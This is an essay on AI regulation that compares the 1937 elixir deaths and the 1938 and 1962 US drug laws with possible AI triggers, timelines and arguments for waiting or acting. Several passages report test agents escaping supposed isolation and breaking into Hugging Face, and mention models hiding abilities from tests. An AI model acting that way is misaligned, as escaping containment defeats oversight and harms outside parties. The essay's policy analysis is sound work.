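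In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee decided to sell sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections, as a liquid. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, as Ballentine (1981) recounts in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, a history published by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It then sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide". *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage*, a medical history of the episode, reports 105 deaths. Many of the victims were children.

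Selling an untested poison as medicine was legal. The FDA could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no authority to recover it. Walter Campbell, who ran the FDA, complained that he had to rely on a "technical and trivial charge of misbranding". The company's owner said, "I do not feel that there was any responsibility on our part." Massengill paid a fine of $26,100, or about $250 for each death.

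A bill to replace the 1906 Act had been stalled in Congress for five years, according to the FDA's account of the law. The deaths helped it pass, with a new requirement that companies show that a drug was safe before selling it. President Roosevelt signed it in June 1938.

The next crisis involved thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, used the 1938 Act to keep it off the American market by repeatedly asking for better evidence of safety. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling them. Previously, companies could start selling if the agency didn't object by a deadline. Thalidomide's problem was safety, though, and the 1938 Act had been enough to block it. Congress acted on effectiveness because a bill on that subject was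 already pending. A disaster can create enough support to pass a law, but Congress is likely to pass whatever bill is already drafted.

### What the 1962 amendments cost

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case against the amendments in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies introduced about 42 new drugs a year between 1951 and 1962, but only about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. Peltzman used the size of the drug market to estimate how many would have appeared without the amendments, and attributed nearly all of the decline to the amendments. He estimated that patients gained a little by spending less on ineffective drugs but lost much more from the drugs that were never introduced, with a net loss equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on medicines.

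Critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962. It also fell in countries without the amendments. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) found that the productivity of drug research fell roughly threefold in Britain during the 1960s and sixfold in the United States. This suggests that American regulation did real damage but caused only part of the decline.

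Peltzman may also have underestimated the benefits. He inferred the value of drugs from how much people bought, but doctors may have prescribed some drugs because they believed false claims, which was the problem Congress wanted to solve. When the FDA reviewed about 3,400 products it had cleared before 1962, it found that roughly 30% did not work as claimed.

Peltzman measured the cost of the 1962 drug amendments, which required proof that a drug works, not the cost of the 1938 requirement to show safety, though people often cite him against any kind of approval before sale. None of the AI bills now in Congress would make a developer prove that its model is useful. His finding is more relevant to the MONITOR Act, which, like the 1962 amendments, would make a company wait for an official's approval.

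### Where the comparison with AI fails

Ballentine notes that a few simple animal tests would have shown that the elixir was poisonous. No test that simple can rule out a behaviour that an AI model shows once in thousands of runs. AI developers therefore could not provide the kind of proof of safety required in 1938, but a law could require evidence that they had looked for particular dangers and could contain them.

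The US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 could begin at the point of sale because a drug kept in a laboratory harms nobody outside it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so an AI law that also began at the point of sale would not have covered them.

AI models also differ from drugs in how easily they can be recalled. The FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to the elixir, and they and their helpers recovered 234 of the 240 gallons. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers in minutes, which weakens the case for checking such models before release. Open-weight models can't be recalled, so the case for checking them before release is stronger than it is for drugs.

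The case for regulation is generally stronger when the harm falls on outsiders. Hugging Face did not choose to deal with OpenAI's agents, whereas patients choose to take a medicine, usually on a doctor's advice. But opponents of new rules can fairly reply that the elixir killed more than 100 people, while the known break-ins have killed nobody.

### If-then commitments

In 2023 some AI researchers proposed "if-then" commitments as a way to agree on rules before a danger appeared. In such a commitment, a developer promises to hold back any model that gains a certain dangerous ability unless certain safeguards are in place. METR promoted the idea under the name "responsible scaling policies", and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky gave the example of a model that could guide a novice through building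 a weapon of mass destruction. A company that considers this decades away can accept the commitment as readily as one that expects it next year, because neither has to add the safeguards or hold back a model until a model has that ability.

The idea spread quickly. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. In a foreword to their report, India's technology minister mentions if-then commitments among the practical ways to reduce severe failures.

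The weakness of a voluntary if-then commitment is that the company writes both the condition and the response, and can change either. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. A statute could keep the if-then form and remove the company's power to revise it. Legislators would then have to choose the condition that triggers the requirement, which is harder than it looks.

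### Six possible triggers

| Trigger | What it measures | How it can fail | Who uses or supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | The size of the training run | Better methods give the same ability for less computation | The EU, California, New York and Illinois |
| Revenue | The size of the business | Misses rich companies with few sales | The three states, together with computation |
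| Tested ability | Whether a model can do something dangerous | Weak testing, models that hide abilities, tests that become too easy | The June executive order, for hacking; OpenAI |
| Serious incident | Harm that has already happened | Comes late, and companies may not notice or report it | Congress in 1938, in effect |
| Fixed date | Nothing about the technology | Companies can lobby for a delay or release models early | The EU, New York and Illinois |
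| Loss of confidence in voluntary compliance | How companies behave | Nobody has defined it, and officials may not want to declare it | Britain's government in 2024 |

**Computation** is the easiest criterion to check, because a developer knows before training starts roughly how much it will use. But a fixed threshold soon goes out of date. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, if training a model takes 10^26 operations today, training an equally capable one in two years would take about 1.25 × 10^25, which is close to the European threshold and far below California's. Developers also improve models after the main training run, and can train a small model on a larger one's outputs.

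A revenue threshold keeps most small companies out of the rules, but it can also exempt a developer that couldn't pay a court judgment, the kind that liability deters least. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest using a company's spending on AI research and development instead. That would cover a well-funded start-up with no customers. A company could still move spending to an affiliate, so the law would have to count spending across the whole corporate group.

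**Tested ability** is the closest of the six to the danger itself, but the measurements are rough. METR measures a model's skill at software tasks by its "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a law applied at 20 hours, the developer could argue from these data that the model fell well short, and a regulator could argue that it reached three times the threshold. In May 2026 METR warned on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

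**A serious incident** is the hardest trigger to dismiss as speculation, but few people defend relying on it alone. It takes effect only after people have been harmed, and it gives developers a reason to interpret "serious" narrowly, as the dispute over whether California's law covered the July break-in has shown. An incident works better as an additional trigger that requires an inspection even when a model has stayed below every other threshold.

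A fixed date gives everyone time to prepare, and nobody can argue about whether it has arrived. Lawmakers can still move it, as the EU did with its date for high-risk systems. A fixed date also applies whether the technology has become more or less dangerous.

In February 2024, the British government said it would consider binding measures if existing safeguards were inadequate and it doubted that companies would carry out voluntary ones. The American accord also allows that its four steps might one day become law. Neither specifies how many broken promises would lead to binding rules. Congress could set a concrete test using the accord's deadlines. If any of the six companies had no external auditor by 31 December 2026, or no minimum internal standards a month later, the corresponding step would become compulsory for all of them. Companies would then have a reason to watch one another, though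 they might also meet the deadlines with the weakest auditor and standards they could find.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* reviewed several of these options in 2025. It generally opposed thresholds based on generic features of a developer, such as its size. It considered computation the most attractive measure of cost, but best combined with other measures. It found risk tests and observed impact promising but difficult to use in practice. A regulator could reasonably use computation or research spending to decide which developers must test their models, then use the test results to decide what else those developers must do. The regulator would also need a way to cover a small model that proved unexpectedly capable.

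### How much can change in 18 months

Most of the SAFE AI Act would start 18 months after it passed. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every d months, then after t months it has grown by a factor of

2^(t/d).

METR's latest estimate comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best public models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double five times in eighteen months, a 32-fold increase. The other rows below use the rates in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), from January.

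| Doubling time | Basis | Growth in 18 months | A one-week task becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | Trend since 2019 | 7-fold | 7 weeks |
| 131 days | Trend since 2023 | 18-fold | 18 weeks |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 update | 32-fold | 32 weeks |
| 89 days | Trend since 2024, as of January | About 70-fold | About 70 weeks |

Even on the slowest trend, a law that Congress wrote for agents capable of a week's work would take effect when agents could do nearly two months' work. That delay does not include the time Congress takes to pass the law. The 1938 Act came about eight months after the elixir deaths, which is quick for Congress, but at the November rate the length of the tasks agents can do would grow almost fivefold in that time.

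The doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which in this case would put the growth between about 23-fold and 47-fold. The time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

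However, a 32-fold increase in task length does not mean that a model is 32 times as capable or dangerous. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models of 2023 and early 2024 had time horizons in the 2-to-30-minute range, so the trends since then probably overstate how fast the underlying ability grew. Beyond 30 minutes, doublings reflect more equal gains in ability.

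The tasks also differ from most work in that a computer can usually check the answers. METR's November update included tasks that require judgment, and models did worse on those. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A law concerned with hacking should probably still assume the fast rate, because it is easy to check whether an agent has gotten into a computer.

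Progress could also speed up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If the 3.6-month doubling time halved, the growth over 18 months would be 1,024-fold. The calculation is so sensitive to a rate that outsiders can barely measure that this figure is a poor basis for planning.

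### Setting a trigger in advance

Congress could avoid much of the delay by passing a law now that takes effect only if a danger appears. Suppose that there is a one-in-five chance that a particular danger is real. If it is, a rule would cost $2 billion a year and prevent $5 billion a year of expected harm, for a net benefit of $3 billion. Waiting for proof and then taking another 18 months to bring in the rule would have an expected cost of

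0.2 × 1.5 × $3 billion = $0.9 billion.

A law with a trigger would save that money if the trigger worked. But the trigger could also go off when the danger was not real, and if Congress took 18 months to correct the mistake, the rule would waste $3 billion. With a false-alarm rate of f, the expected waste is 0.8 × f × $3 billion. That exceeds $0.9 billion when f is above 37.5%, so on these numbers the law is worse than waiting only if the trigger is very unreliable.

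Legislators would be writing the trigger for systems they have not seen, and they would be unlikely to forecast those systems' abilities better than a specialist. Cotra, who is a specialist, predicted in January 2026 that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. By early March one model had reached about 12 hours, and she thought her forecast much too conservative. By November the figure was about a working week, near the top of her January range.

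A rule can also measure the wrong thing. A law written in 2023 might well have required tests of one model working alone. Much of the danger from the July agents came from hundreds of them working together, which such tests would have missed.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows a partial solution from banking. After the crisis of 2008, regulators made banks hold more capital when lending grew unusually fast. Mehta would similarly tighten controls on models used inside AI companies when capabilities grew quickly across the industry. The controls would include network isolation, audits and limits on how fast a company can deploy new systems. He would score each model's potential for damage as

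C × A × R,

where C is the computation used to train it, and A and R are its autonomy and reach, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

The score will be too low if the last term, reach, is underestimated. If OpenAI had assigned its supposedly isolated test agents a reach of 0.01 and they then got onto the internet, where their true reach was 0.5, the score would have been 50 times too low. Mehta therefore sets a minimum reach for any highly capable model, so that nobody can treat one as harmless just because it is meant to stay in a sealed environment.

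Mehta also avoids relying on a single threshold, because it would tempt developers to stop just short of it or test their models half-heartedly. Recent growth would set the basic level of control, and a model that passed a dangerous-ability test announced beforehand would face stricter controls at once. The regulator would have to respond publicly to the growth figures but could depart from them. That discretion helps when the measure is wrong, though it also lets a regulator under political pressure explain away a warning. Mehta proposes starting with a voluntary pilot to show whether the scores meant anything before a statute relied on them.

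### The case for waiting

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton, give the fullest argument against hurrying in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish the invention of an AI method from its use in products and its spread through the economy. That spread is slow because organisations have to change how they work, and it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign them around it. If AI is similar, its effects will arrive over decades, and regulators will have time to learn from smaller failures.

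They want governments to build resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source, and they support transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They oppose attempts to confine powerful AI to a few licensed companies, because that would concentrate power and leave society badly prepared if one of those companies failed or the technology leaked.

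Evidence from inside AI companies gives them some support. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. Faisal reports Naam's estimates that models complete real tasks 80% of the time when the tasks are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes long at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as high, respectively. Naam also finds that real-world ability at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart implied. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised to see models fall short on open-ended tasks.

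If AI's ability to do real work is growing slowly, the 18-month delay matters less, and a premature rule is more likely to be a mistake. Such mistakes are hard to see, as with the new drugs that Peltzman argued regulation kept off the market.

The best reply is that the summer's break-ins did not depend on AI spreading through the economy. Hugging Face had not adopted OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI had not released the main model. Slow adoption gives society time to prepare for harm that comes through customers, but not for harm that comes straight from a developer's laboratory. The agents also did not need to be reliable, because hundreds of them were trying and one success would have been enough to get in.

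Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the agents got out through ordinary security failures, which ordinary precautions such as isolating machines and limiting access would fix. That seems right, and it is also a reason to make those precautions compulsory, since they would be worth having whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology.

### The case for acting on incomplete evidence

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" that arises because AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. They favor neither acting early nor waiting, and their report makes no policy recommendations.

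Those who favor acting now argue that Congress can repeal a premature rule, but no one can recall a pathogen or a downloaded model. Several AI companies applied this reasoning to themselves in 2025, when they added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A law could adopt the same standard for the few dangers that would be enormous and irreversible.

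Waiting produces useful evidence only if someone is free to collect and publish it. Anthropic let METR study its research but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check much of the evidence behind them. Mowshowitz takes the assessment as a sign that time is running out, while Naam, who thinks the alarming forecasts are wrong, calls the redactions "irresponsible". Both want more disclosure, though they agree on little else. A government that wants to wait for better evidence therefore has a good reason to make disclosure compulsory first.

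The strongest objection is that rules are much harder to repeal in practice than in theory. The United States still has the drug approval system from 1962, and companies that have paid to comply with a rule may defend it because it keeps out competitors. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, as when a patient dies before AI helps find a cure. If the mere possibility of catastrophe were enough to justify a rule, Congress could justify banning almost anything.

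These points count heavily against a broad licensing system based on speculation. They have much less force against light duties that would be useful in most futures, such as reporting break-ins, monitoring tests as they run and giving someone the power to stop them. Congress could set an expiry date for more burdensome rules. The federal assault weapons ban, passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. An expiry date would prevent a bad AI rule from staying in force just because nobody repealed it, but a good rule could also lapse if Congress failed to renew it.
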